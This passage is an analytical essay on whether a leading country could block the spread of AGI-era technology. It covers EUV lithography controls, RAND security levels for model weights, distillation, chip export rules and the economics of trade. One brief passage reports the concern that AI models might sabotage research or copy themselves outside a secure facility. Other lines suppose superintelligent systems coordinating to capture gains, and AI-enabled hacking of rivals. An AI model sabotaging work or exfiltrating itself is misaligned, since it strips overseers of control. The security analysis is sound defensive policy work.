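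Smuggling an EUV machine would be much harder than smuggling was in Georgian England, because the machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs extensive installation, calibration and servicing. Liu (2026) writes in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that when the US commerce secretary reportedly worried in 2026 that the technology had reached China, ASML denied it and some people in the industry laughed.

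China has instead tried to build its own EUV machine. A secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. Reuters' sources said it could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip, and reports from the second half of 2026 say the same.

The light source is one of China's main difficulties in building EUV machines. In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines deliver about 600 watts, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), and a group in Harbin has reached about 100. China also lacks mirrors as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

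Forecasts of when China will succeed differ by about a decade, partly because they refer to different achievements. The Chinese government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, and people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. But making a few working chips is much easier than running profitably all day in a factory. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) estimates that China might reach large-scale commercial use between 2037 and 2039, 18 to 20 years after ASML's customers. This estimate adds 12 to 14 years, based on ASML's experience, to the date of the Chinese prototype. Analysts at UBS also think China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), and the experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress,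 but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) are similarly doubtful.

Low and colleagues base their dates on the history of a single company, ASML, so they treat them as a starting point. China could be faster because it knows which approach worked. For example, ASML tried xenon as its light source before settling on tin droplets, and China can skip that step. Increasingly capable AI could also write the machines' software and run better simulations, though many experiments would still take time. But China could be slower because its suppliers have much less experience. ASML relied on 5,100 suppliers, several of them already the best in the world at what they did, and one bad component can hold up the whole machine.

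### How lithography knowledge gets to China

Reuters' sources said reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. Experts working abroad could get signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000 or more, according to government documents that Reuters reviewed. Some recruits worked under false names, even among former colleagues they recognised. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while cameras film their desks, and they get bonuses when they succeed.

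The project also uses parts from old ASML machines and the secondhand market, sometimes bought through intermediaries that hide the real customer. One Chinese-made DUV machine reportedly contains Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (Stanciuc 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Foreign parts let Chinese engineers make progress before their own suppliers are ready, but leave China exposed if the supply stops.

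China is further along with DUV. It planned to build about five immersion machines, the more advanced type, in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. ASML installs about 130 in a typical year. The Financial Times compared the Chinese design with an ASML machine from 2008. Tom's Hardware reports that the first machines are going to chipmakers for testing, with no published figures for speed or precision.

### What the lithography controls cost

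The controls have reduced ASML's business in China, but customers elsewhere have more than made up for it so far. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and about 20% in the first part of 2026. In July the company raised its forecast of total sales for the year to between €43 billion and €45 billion. The American toolmaker Applied Materials expects to lose $600 million to $710 million of Chinese revenue in its current financial year.

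The larger harm to the countries imposing the controls may be that Chinese chipmakers now have a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers, which is the effect Britain's industrialists had warned about. The chipmakers had shown little interest in domestic lithography machines while they could buy better ones from ASML. The memory-chip maker YMTC got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before American restrictions hit it in 2022, and it is now moving towards factories that use mostly Chinese tools. Across the industry, the domestic share of equipment purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in three years.

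An article in American Affairs concludes that the American strategy has failed because Chinese companies and officials responded so effectively. This conclusion is more convincing for other chipmaking equipment than for lithography. Chinese suppliers hold more than 40% of the domestic market for tools that etch silicon or deposit thin films on it, but only 18% of the market for lithography, mostly in its least demanding uses. Without EUV, China remains stuck at about the generation of chips that Taiwan's TSMC began producing in 2018.

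The controls did not cause the whole lag, though. China was already far behind when the American pressure began, 17 years after ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001. If ASML had been free to sell, Chinese factories would probably have been using its machines for years. But China might then have put less effort into learning to build them, so the controls may have brought forward the day when it can make its own.

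### Can complexity protect a technology without a ban?

Some technologies are hard to copy even when a rival can buy examples. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Germany put a rival to Britain's revolutionary battleship, HMS Dreadnought, into service about three years after the British ship. A century later, China was still struggling to match American fighter jets, despite extensive espionage and far better communications than Germany had.

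Jet engines have become harder to copy. In the 1940s Britain sold the Soviet Union some Rolls-Royce Nene engines, and Soviet engineers were producing copies within about two years. Modern turbofans have many more parts that must survive extreme heat and stress, and small mistakes in the metal or the manufacturing can ruin them. China had access to Russian engines and began developing its WS-10 turbofan in the 1980s, but only got it into regular service around 2010. Part of the difficulty is reliability, since even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, as Gilli and Gilli point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

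In War on the Rocks, they also emphasise tacit knowledge, quoting the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that governments would not need export controls if complexity were enough to stop weapons technology from spreading. It adds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, which gives countries a legal way to get advanced weapons. In 2014, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, attributed the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing combined with technology from abroad, some of it stolen.

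Events since 2019 fit a weaker version of the argument, in which complexity slows copying but does not prevent it if a country is willing to work at it for decades. China has replaced the Russian engines in its J-20 stealth fighters with its own.

### What made the difference

A sample was enough to copy the Nene jet engine but not modern turbofans, and a complete EUV machine would probably not be enough to copy that technology either. When a sample is enough, a government has to prevent every sale and theft. Otherwise, the country copying the technology also needs experienced people and suppliers, which gives a government more chances to delay it.

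Tacit knowledge protects a technology only while the people who have it stay where they are. Slater took about a year to get mechanized cotton spinning working in Rhode Island, where having the machines had not been enough. Former ASML engineers seem to have brought chipmaking know-how to Shenzhen in a similar way. Democracies find it hard to stop people from taking such knowledge abroad. ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing.

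Controls are much easier to enforce when only one company makes the product. The US government had to persuade only the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China, whereas CoCom needed many governments to police thousands of companies. ASML, which makes the machines, also bars its main suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. Still, Reuters' sources said China's prototype EUV machine uses restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

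The follower's ability to absorb technology mattered in every case. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and could direct a large part of its industry towards a single bomb, but it was much worse at producing millions of reliable computer components. America had craftsmen who could build what Slater described. China has money, engineers and an enormous domestic market for chips, which makes it a stronger follower in lithography than the Soviet Union was in computing.

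These comparisons rest on a few cases that are not a random sample. Governments try to block the spread of the most important technologies, which are also the ones rivals try hardest to copy. Famous leaks are also better documented than secrets that were kept. The Byzantine Empire guarded the recipe for Greek fire, a weapon that burned on water, so well that historians still don't know what was in it. Some modern military secrets may have lasted for decades without outsiders knowing there was anything to copy.

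All of these delays would matter a great deal if growth were fast enough. If output doubled every year, a leader whose whole economy was four years ahead would produce 94% of the combined output of two otherwise equal countries. But the four-year lag was for a single weapon, and the EUV delay, seven years so far, is for a single kind of machine. Britain tried to stop the machinery and skilled workers of entire industries from leaving, which is closer to what a country would have to do to dominate world output, and it could not enforce its laws.

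## What would a state have to do to block diffusion after AGI?

A government that wanted to keep its country ahead after AGI could guard the AI itself (the trained model, the methods for building it and the chips that run it). It could also guard everything the AI invented, from robots to new ways of making steel. Guarding the AI would take a very expensive security programme, but at a fairly small number of sites. To guard the inventions, the government would have to control much of what the country makes and sells, which is closer to what Britain tried and failed to do with textile machinery.

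Technology could leave the country through at least six channels, and each would need different measures.

| Channel | What would close it | Who would enforce it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Isolated, guarded data centres | AI companies, defence and intelligence agencies | Construction, slower work |
| People | Vetting, travel limits, splitting up knowledge | AI companies, security services | Slower research, lost staff |
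| Publication and demonstration | Silence about methods and results | AI companies, universities, government | Less scientific exchange |
| Access to AI services | Refusing or screening foreign customers | AI companies, government | Lost sales |
| Chips and remote computing | Export licences, checks on customers | Export officials, allies, data centres | Lost sales, constant enforcement |
| Products that rivals can take apart | Bans on selling the products and the machines that make them | Customs, every exporter, allies | Lost trade in most new technology |

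### Protecting the model from theft

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without repeating any of the research. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of protection, based on which attackers each level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it could probably stop |
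|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the target is for the attacking state. SL4 should stop the kind of operation that the top states can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 is for the few targets they care about most, which would almost certainly include the first AGI. RAND defines SL5 only as security that could plausibly stop most of those attempts.

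*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the top security level. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion and the support of a state's spying network.

Under the draft, the model runs on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in enclaves inside that network, each in a single building, and the connection out of an enclave is too slow to send the weights through. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about nine months to send at one megabit per second. The buildings meet American intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secrets, including shielding against stray signals from the computers. Staff go through deep background checks, and two people must approve any critical operation on the model.

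All this would slow an AI company down. Engineers could run only approved code near the weights, and would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues say this might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, which would be a serious problem if the largest models needed more electricity than one site could supply.

Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The project would involve the Defense and Energy departments, intelligence agencies, AI companies and chipmakers. When Nevo wrote, no facility could both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) contains a design for SL5 data centres that run finished models, in which some links carry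 data in only one direction.

Timing may be a bigger problem than money. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research unless something changes. A leader that waited for AGI before it started building SL5 could have its model stolen before the security was ready.

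AGI would help both attackers and defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the developers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. But the same model can also find flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. If the leader's AI were months ahead, it could find most of the flaws before a rival did, as Kokotajlo expects, but the rival would need only one that the leader had missed.

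AI systems could also become insider threats. Thiergart and colleagues warn that models might sabotage research or copy themselves to computers outside the facility if they have goals their developers did not intend, or if an enemy has tampered with them.

### Keeping the methods secret

Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it exists in documents, code, conversations and people's heads. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts on how AI companies could protect this know-how. The experts pointed out that some of the most valuable ideas are very short. The idea behind the transformer, the design most of today's language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

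The RAND report lists 44 ways to steal such ideas, many of which do not involve hacking. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away by accident. A stolen idea can stay useful for longer than a stolen model, since a rival can build it into every later model. But the rival still needs chips, data and good engineers to use it.

RAND also has five security levels for ideas. At the highest level, people who know the most sensitive ideas work only at approved sites, accept limits on travel, and may have to live on site. Nobody with access to one of the most secret projects can work on another, which makes it hard to combine ideas from different areas of research. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies could vet their staff well enough without the government's help.

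The experts broadly agreed that such measures would be costly, but disagreed about whether the extra security was worth it. Only one of them had a background in AI research, so the group probably knew more about stopping spies than about how much the measures would harm research.

Kokotajlo expects secrecy to get easier once AI does the research, because few people will know anything worth leaking. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. A secret known to 1,000 people then has about a 0.004% chance of lasting the year, while one known to 20 people has an 82% chance. The AI systems would also have to avoid leaking secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company's internal AI assistants might show secret material to employees who don't have permission to see it.

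Companies would also have to stop publishing their methods and be careful about what they demonstrated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce. To stop ideas from spreading this way completely, a company would have to hide what its AI could do as well as how it worked.

A government could probably make a few laboratories keep their results secret. It would be much harder to do this with every university and company that used AGI for research, and scientists would no longer be able to learn from each other's work. AGI would also produce many more results to hide, and some, such as a sudden jump in a country's output, would be impossible to hide for long.

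### Limiting who can use the AI

Anyone who pays for an AI model's answers can save them and use them to train another model, a practice called distillation. Fedasiuk (2026) therefore argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable. He proposes instead to punish companies that collect answers through industrial-scale fraud. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies that had built their models on "theft".

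American AI companies do much of the enforcement themselves, using safeguards that make distillation harder. Some evidence suggests these work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but was behind schedule. One unnamed person said better safeguards were part of the reason. In the same month, though, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said it matched models about three to four times as large.

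Fedasiuk expects a successful crackdown to slow Chinese progress but not stop it, because Chinese companies also do serious research. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in how the company trained it, not to copying.

A company can restrict the channel further by choosing who gets the model at all, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. To block diffusion, a government would have to keep such limits in place for foreign customers indefinitely and impose them on every company with a comparable model.

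AGI might mean that AI companies lose less by turning customers away. Thiergart and colleagues expect the economic value of frontier models to come increasingly from research that the companies do for themselves, and less from selling access.

Davidson also wonders whether American companies could sell their AI's services abroad but instruct the AI not to help customers copy new technology. This would preserve some of the income while blocking some of the diffusion. But customers could still learn from whatever the AI made for them, and a government would have to check that every company had given its AI the same instructions.

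### Controlling chips and rented computing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips ought to be easier to control than ideas, because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make them. Even so, the government has repeatedly had to fix gaps in the policy, and has sometimes loosened it.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Four months later, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system. This may have let Chinese companies get advanced chips through their overseas subsidiaries without the necessary licences (Quartz, 2026). In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs American export controls, said that such purchases had required a licence since 2023. In January 2026 BIS had also begun to consider some sales to China, including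 of Nvidia's H200 chip, case by case instead of normally refusing them (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

Smuggling is another problem. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Chinese companies have also rented computing power in other countries, which earlier rules did not clearly prevent. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve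 such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Enforcing it will take a lot of cooperation, because data-centre operators around the world will have to find out who owns their customers, and suppliers will have to find out whom the data centres serve. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so producing it also took several parts of the American government.

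The same rule abolished an export control on model weights that was part of the January 2025 system, even as the United States tightens its control over the chips that run AI models.

So far, most of the evidence about the rule's effects consists of predictions by people inside the affected companies. They told The Business Times that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, expects its major releases to come 12 months or more apart, instead of six, if it loses overseas computing entirely. Z.AI's delayed model might slip to early 2027 or later. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips has fallen 7% since the end of October, and Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rule may have contributed to the lower price, but such prices can fall for many reasons.

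How much a longer gap between releases would add to the copying lag depends on how much each release improves. Say the gap between Moonshot's releases doubled from six months to 12. If each new model still came as close to the American frontier on release day as the last one did, the average lag would grow by only three months, because Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. But if each release brought no more improvement than before, Moonshot would progress at half speed, and it would fall another six months behind every year if American companies kept their pace.

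Anthropic believes closing the remaining gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation could give the United States and its allies a 12- to 24-month lead in AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from these policies, so its estimate is partly advocacy. If a lead in AI produced an equally long lead in economic output between two otherwise equal economies, and output doubled every year, the leader would produce 67% to 80% of their combined output.

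Chip controls can also limit the damage when technology leaks through another channel, since a rival with a stolen model can run only as many copies as its chips allow. But the Reuters investigation of distillation suggests that the practice could weaken chip controls, because Chinese companies can build on American models instead of developing every ability themselves.

AGI would make chips even more valuable, because each one could run more or better AI workers, so smugglers would have more to gain. But AI could also help officials search shipping and ownership records, and rivals might take a long time to replace American chips with their own. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That gap could narrow if AI helped Chinese engineers solve their manufacturing problems.

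### Guarding everything the AI invents

Even if the leading state kept its AI completely secret, it would have to decide whether to sell what the AI invented. If it sold these products, foreign buyers could take them apart, as Davidson warns. It could ban exports to its rivals, but then its other customers would have to enforce the ban too. If it didn't trust them to do so, it would have to ban exports to everyone.

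The number of products would also be a problem. Today's chip controls cover a small part of the economy. If AGI produced ten years' worth of normal technical progress every year, officials would have to decide whether to restrict roughly ten times as many new products. AI could do much of the assessment, but companies would have reason to use their own AI to argue for exemptions.

A leading state might be able to trade and still slow diffusion by selling goods that reveal little about how they were made. For example, it could export steel but not the robots that make it. This would be much easier to enforce than a ban on all trade, though it would not satisfy customers who wanted the robots themselves.

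Davidson also thinks much of the new technology would start out abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States and American AI companies would want to use them. For example, their AI might instruct workers in Germany to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if American AI is far ahead. In that case, the US government could not block diffusion just by controlling what crosses its borders.

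The state leading in AI would have to keep its companies' AI out of foreign factories and build up industry at home, which would slow its start. If it had a quarter of the world's factories, its AI would start with a quarter of the industrial capacity it could have used worldwide. Making up that difference would take two doublings, or two years if capacity doubled every year. An alliance that included countries with a lot of industry, such as Germany and Japan, would face a shorter delay, but more governments would have to keep the secrets.

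If the leading country protects its AI, it might have less need to protect the inventions that AI produces. Followers with much weaker AI might copy its robots too slowly to keep up, so its government might let companies sell robots and concentrate on protecting the AI that designed them. This would work only while the followers' AI stayed far behind. Even then, outdated robots could raise the followers' output a lot.

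### Would a lead in AI make secrecy cheap?

Kokotajlo thinks a leader with much better AI could keep its secrets fairly easily. Davidson thinks blocking diffusion would take a large, coordinated government effort.

Guarding only the AI would probably cost little compared with the size of the economy. Even $50 billion for secure data centres would be less than 0.2% of a year's American output. With AI doing the research, a company would also need to vet and restrict far fewer people.

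But companies would be unlikely to reach SL5 alone. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), it requires powers and facilities that only a government has. Companies also have too little reason to pay for it, because each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last and most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Even with AGI, SL5 would still need guarded buildings and trustworthy hardware, which take years to prepare. So Davidson seems right that the government would have to be heavily involved, even if Kokotajlo is right that the secrets would be easier to keep.

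The faster output grows, the less time secrets have to last. If output doubled every month, a leader would have to keep each new technology from the follower for only about three months to hold 90% of the combined output of two otherwise equal countries. DeepSeek took four months to follow OpenAI's o1 with a reasoning model, so a leader might need very little secrecy if copying were no faster than it is now. If output doubled every year, the secrets would have to last more than three years, far longer than the current lag between American and Chinese AI models.

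Binder's estimate of one doubling a year therefore favours Davidson's view that blocking would be a big undertaking. Kokotajlo's view is more plausible if growth is much faster and copying does not speed up as much.

Davidson's view is also more convincing for everything the AI invents. The United States has struggled to control sales of one type of product, chips, and a country trying to dominate world output would have to control thousands. But American policy is a poor guide to what a determined government could achieve, because the United States has also wanted some of the chip sales it restricts to go ahead.

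AGI could make it easier for a government to coordinate an effort to block diffusion. Today, a ban works only if officials, customs inspectors and company managers cooperate. Davidson suggests that a small group that had seized power might use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. The group could then block sales without having to persuade anyone.

### Costs nobody has added up

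Nobody has estimated what it would cost to close all six channels. Nevo's figure of tens of billions covers secure data centres but not the loss from slower research inside them, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe but do not quantify. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not say how much computing power its November rule would affect. The largest cost might be lost sales of AI services and new products, which nobody can estimate well without knowing what AGI would be worth to foreign customers.

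It is also unclear how much each measure would delay diffusion. In the simple version of Gan's model, cutting the rate of copying by 80% would eventually make the gap between a leader and a slower follower five times as large. Closing four of five channels would achieve this if each carried a fifth of what the follower copied.

But the channels may carry much of the same information. A follower that can no longer question the leader's AI might learn the same things from a former employee, so closing four of five channels could achieve very little. Nobody has measured how easily one channel can replace another. A government could therefore spend tens of billions on protecting its data centres without knowing whether this had extended its lead by a week or a year.

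## Would firms and governments give up the gains from trade to block diffusion?

AI companies probably would not give up the gains from trade unless a government made them. Their systems would earn the most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. A government that wanted a larger share of world output would have to forbid sales that made its own country richer. The United States already forbids some such sales to China, though not consistently. In June 2026 it cut off everyone abroad, including allies, from two AI models, but the ban lasted only 18 days.

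### Why AI companies would sell abroad

AGI would give the leading country an enormous supply of cognitive labour. But a robot design is worth little without a factory to build the robot in, and each extra AI engineer working on the same factory adds less than the one before. Davidson therefore expects very large gains from spreading the leader's AI labour across the world's factories.

A simple model illustrates this. Suppose four countries have one unit of physical capital each, and output in each country is

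Y = √(AI labour × physical capital)

Only the leader has AI labour, and it has four units. If it uses them all at home, it produces 2. If it puts one unit in each of the four countries, each country produces 1, so total output is 4. In a competitive market, half of this would go to the owners of the AI and half to the owners of the physical capital. The leader would then earn 2.5, a quarter more than by keeping its AI at home, but the other three countries would earn 1.5 between them, so the leader would no longer have all of the output. The model ignores what the other three would have produced with human workers.

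In Davidson's German example, American AI helps local workers build robots in existing factories, so nobody would have to smuggle a robot out of America or work out how to make one.

AI companies already depend on foreign customers. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Davidson points out that a ban on foreign sales would cost American AI companies a lot of revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

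### Output in Germany, income in America

Even if the robots are made in Germany, Germans might not get most of the money. Suppose a German factory adds €100 million of value to the materials it buys, and €60 million of that goes to the American owners of the AI. How this affects each country's output depends on who owns the factory.

If a German company owns it and buys AI services from the United States, those services are an American export. Germany's output rises by €40 million and America's by €60 million. If an American company owns the factory and runs its AI on computers there, the whole €100 million counts as German output, although €60 million of it is American income. (Companies can shift some of this on paper by changing what one branch charges another.)

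Forecasts of a country's share of world output could therefore differ greatly from forecasts of its share of world income. Davidson thinks it matters where production happens, partly because the German government can tax production in Germany. He also asks whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital. Most income might then go to Americans even if most production stayed abroad, unless other governments blocked the purchases or taxed the profits heavily.

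Kokotajlo agreed that countries would collect a substantial part of the profits if they kept their power to tax, but he doubted that the money would help them much. He expected the leading AI company to keep its best AI and machines for itself and refuse to sell anything that could help others compete with it.

### What each sale gives away

When an American company sells a robot to a German one, both expect to gain. But other German companies can also learn from the robot, and neither the buyer nor the seller takes this into account. Economists call such a side effect an externality. This one makes the world richer but reduces America's share of world output. Companies have no reason to care about that share, so they will sell more than a government trying to dominate world output would want.

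Suppose the leader would produce 60 units of output without trade and the followers 40. Trade raises these figures to 66 and 44, which leaves the leader's share of the total at 60%. If the followers also learn enough to produce another 10, their output reaches 54 and the leader's share falls to 55%, even though the leader is 10% richer than it would have been without trade.

A perfectly coordinated leader could charge for what the followers learn. If they paid 6, the leader's income would be 72 and the followers' 48. The leader would keep 60% of total income, and both sides would be 20% better off than without trade. To get 60% of future output as well, the leader would have to invest the money at home.

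Forethought's notes to Davidson's essay say that such deals should be possible in principle but would take very impressive coordination. No German company would want to pay for what other German companies learn. Each follower's government would prefer its neighbours to pay, since it could learn from their machines. Companies in the leading country would be tempted to leave out the charge when competing for the same customer. The right price would also be hard to set, because nobody would know in advance how much the buyers would learn.

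The United States has tried a crude version of this charge. Nvidia's H200 chips for China went through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). If the tariff applied to all of them, it raised about $600 million. But a flat rate has little to do with how much the sales help China catch up, which depends mostly on the AI that Chinese companies can build with the chips. That AI might be worth far more than 25% of the chips' price.

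### Could the leader keep most of the gains?

Davidson thinks German manufacturers might get most of the gains from trade if several American AI companies competed to work with them. Kokotajlo doubts competition would be that strong. He expects few AI companies, and thinks superintelligent systems would be clever enough to coordinate with each other and take most of the gains unless very strong regulation prevented it. In the four-country model, a single seller could take almost all of the 1.5 that would otherwise go to the other countries, because those countries produce nothing without its AI. Real German manufacturers could fall back on human workers or weaker AI, so they would keep more of the gains.

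Kokotajlo compares the situation to European colonial trade. In 1500, most of the world's workers and raw materials were outside Europe, and several European countries and companies competed for them. Europeans still ended up with most of the gains. They also built factories, mines and railways in Africa, Asia and the Americas without losing their lead. Kokotajlo thinks much of this happened through fairly peaceful trade.

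Davidson called the colonial analogy chilling. It shows that a country can have the machines on its soil and still not catch up. But colonial powers often used force and took control of taxation, so colonial history is weaker evidence about a Germany that still governs itself.

High prices would not necessarily stop diffusion, either. Suppose one American company controls AGI and uses it to invent everything itself. It would have a strong reason to stop German customers from using its AI to copy those inventions. But if it sells AI to many American companies that do the inventing, it can also profit by selling AI to German companies that copy their inventions. In that case, Davidson sees no reason why American manufacturers would stay ahead of German ones unless the government stepped in.

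A company could also get many of the gains from trade without selling the machines that make other machines. Kokotajlo imagines one that sells drugs, films, video games and software to the rest of the world, and spends the money on raw materials and labour for its own robot industry. A whole country would find this strategy much harder to follow, because any one of its companies could make money by selling those machines.

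### Suppliers that can wait

The leader might also have to share its profits with foreign suppliers. Suppose the leading AI company wants to combine its AI with ASML's knowledge to make better chipmaking machines. ASML has no competitor for the most advanced machines, so it could ask for a large part of the profits. If the AI company refused, ASML could wait six months until a rival's AI was nearly as good and make a deal with the rival instead, which would help the rival partly catch up.

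Kokotajlo thought a company with superintelligent AI could get around this by buying ASML, bribing its employees to leave, or hacking its computers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work against ASML's offline computers, but he agreed that an AI company with superhuman skills in persuasion and strategy would be more likely to succeed. The Dutch government could also block a takeover, although the AI company might lobby it too.

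ASML's threat to wait depends on a rival catching up soon. If the leader could sabotage its rivals for years, ASML would have nobody else to deal with. ASML would also lose sales while it waited, and the AI company might build the machines without it.

ASML is an extreme case, and Kokotajlo thinks suppliers of robots and raw materials would find it much harder to hold out together. But if foreign suppliers claimed half the profits from new technology, the leader would have half as much to reinvest, and the suppliers' countries could invest the rest.

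### Who would make the effort?

A government might accept lower output now because it expected to be richer later. Growth will presumably level off at some point, and a country with a larger share of world output by then might have more in total. But according to Forethought's notes, this could backfire, because world output might level off at a lower level if there were less trade.

Davidson also thinks many Americans would object to shutting out fellow democracies and making the whole world poorer, themselves included, just so that their country could dominate.

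An alliance against authoritarian states would face less of this resistance. It would also give up less trade, since American companies could still use German factories and buy ASML's machines. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States produces about 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. Together they produce 50.5%, barely more than the half an alliance would need. At today's shares, the alliance would fall below half if Japan left, though South Korea and Taiwan could make up some of the loss. Each large member could therefore demand a lot in return for staying. If China led on AI, it might form its own alliance.

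A single national AI project would be easier to coordinate, because it would have no domestic competitors trying to win foreign customers. But to make the country dominant, the government would still have to ensure that American manufacturers benefited more than foreign ones.

A small group that had seized power might want to dominate the world for its own sake, and it would not have to worry about voters who preferred cheaper goods. The chance of such a coup therefore also matters for forecasts of world output.

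### What the United States has been willing to do

Current American policy is to export AI to allies and restrict it for China. In March 2026, an under secretary of commerce said that America's leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). Two weeks later, the department invited groups of companies to propose complete AI packages for foreign customers, with a deadline of 30 June (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026).

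These packages include chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Selected companies may get faster decisions on export licences, and the programme excludes Chinese companies and technology, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). If this policy continued after AGI, it would help bring about Davidson's German scenario.

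While applications were still open, the same department cut off foreign access to the best publicly available AI. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Fable and Mythos models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans.

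The government then allowed the release of the models to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It withdrew the order completely on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

The episode shows that the American government can cut off its closest allies almost overnight. It is weaker evidence that the government would do so for years to gain a larger share of world output, because Anthropic linked the order to national security, not economic competition. AGI would greatly increase both the value of foreign sales and the value of a lead over other countries.

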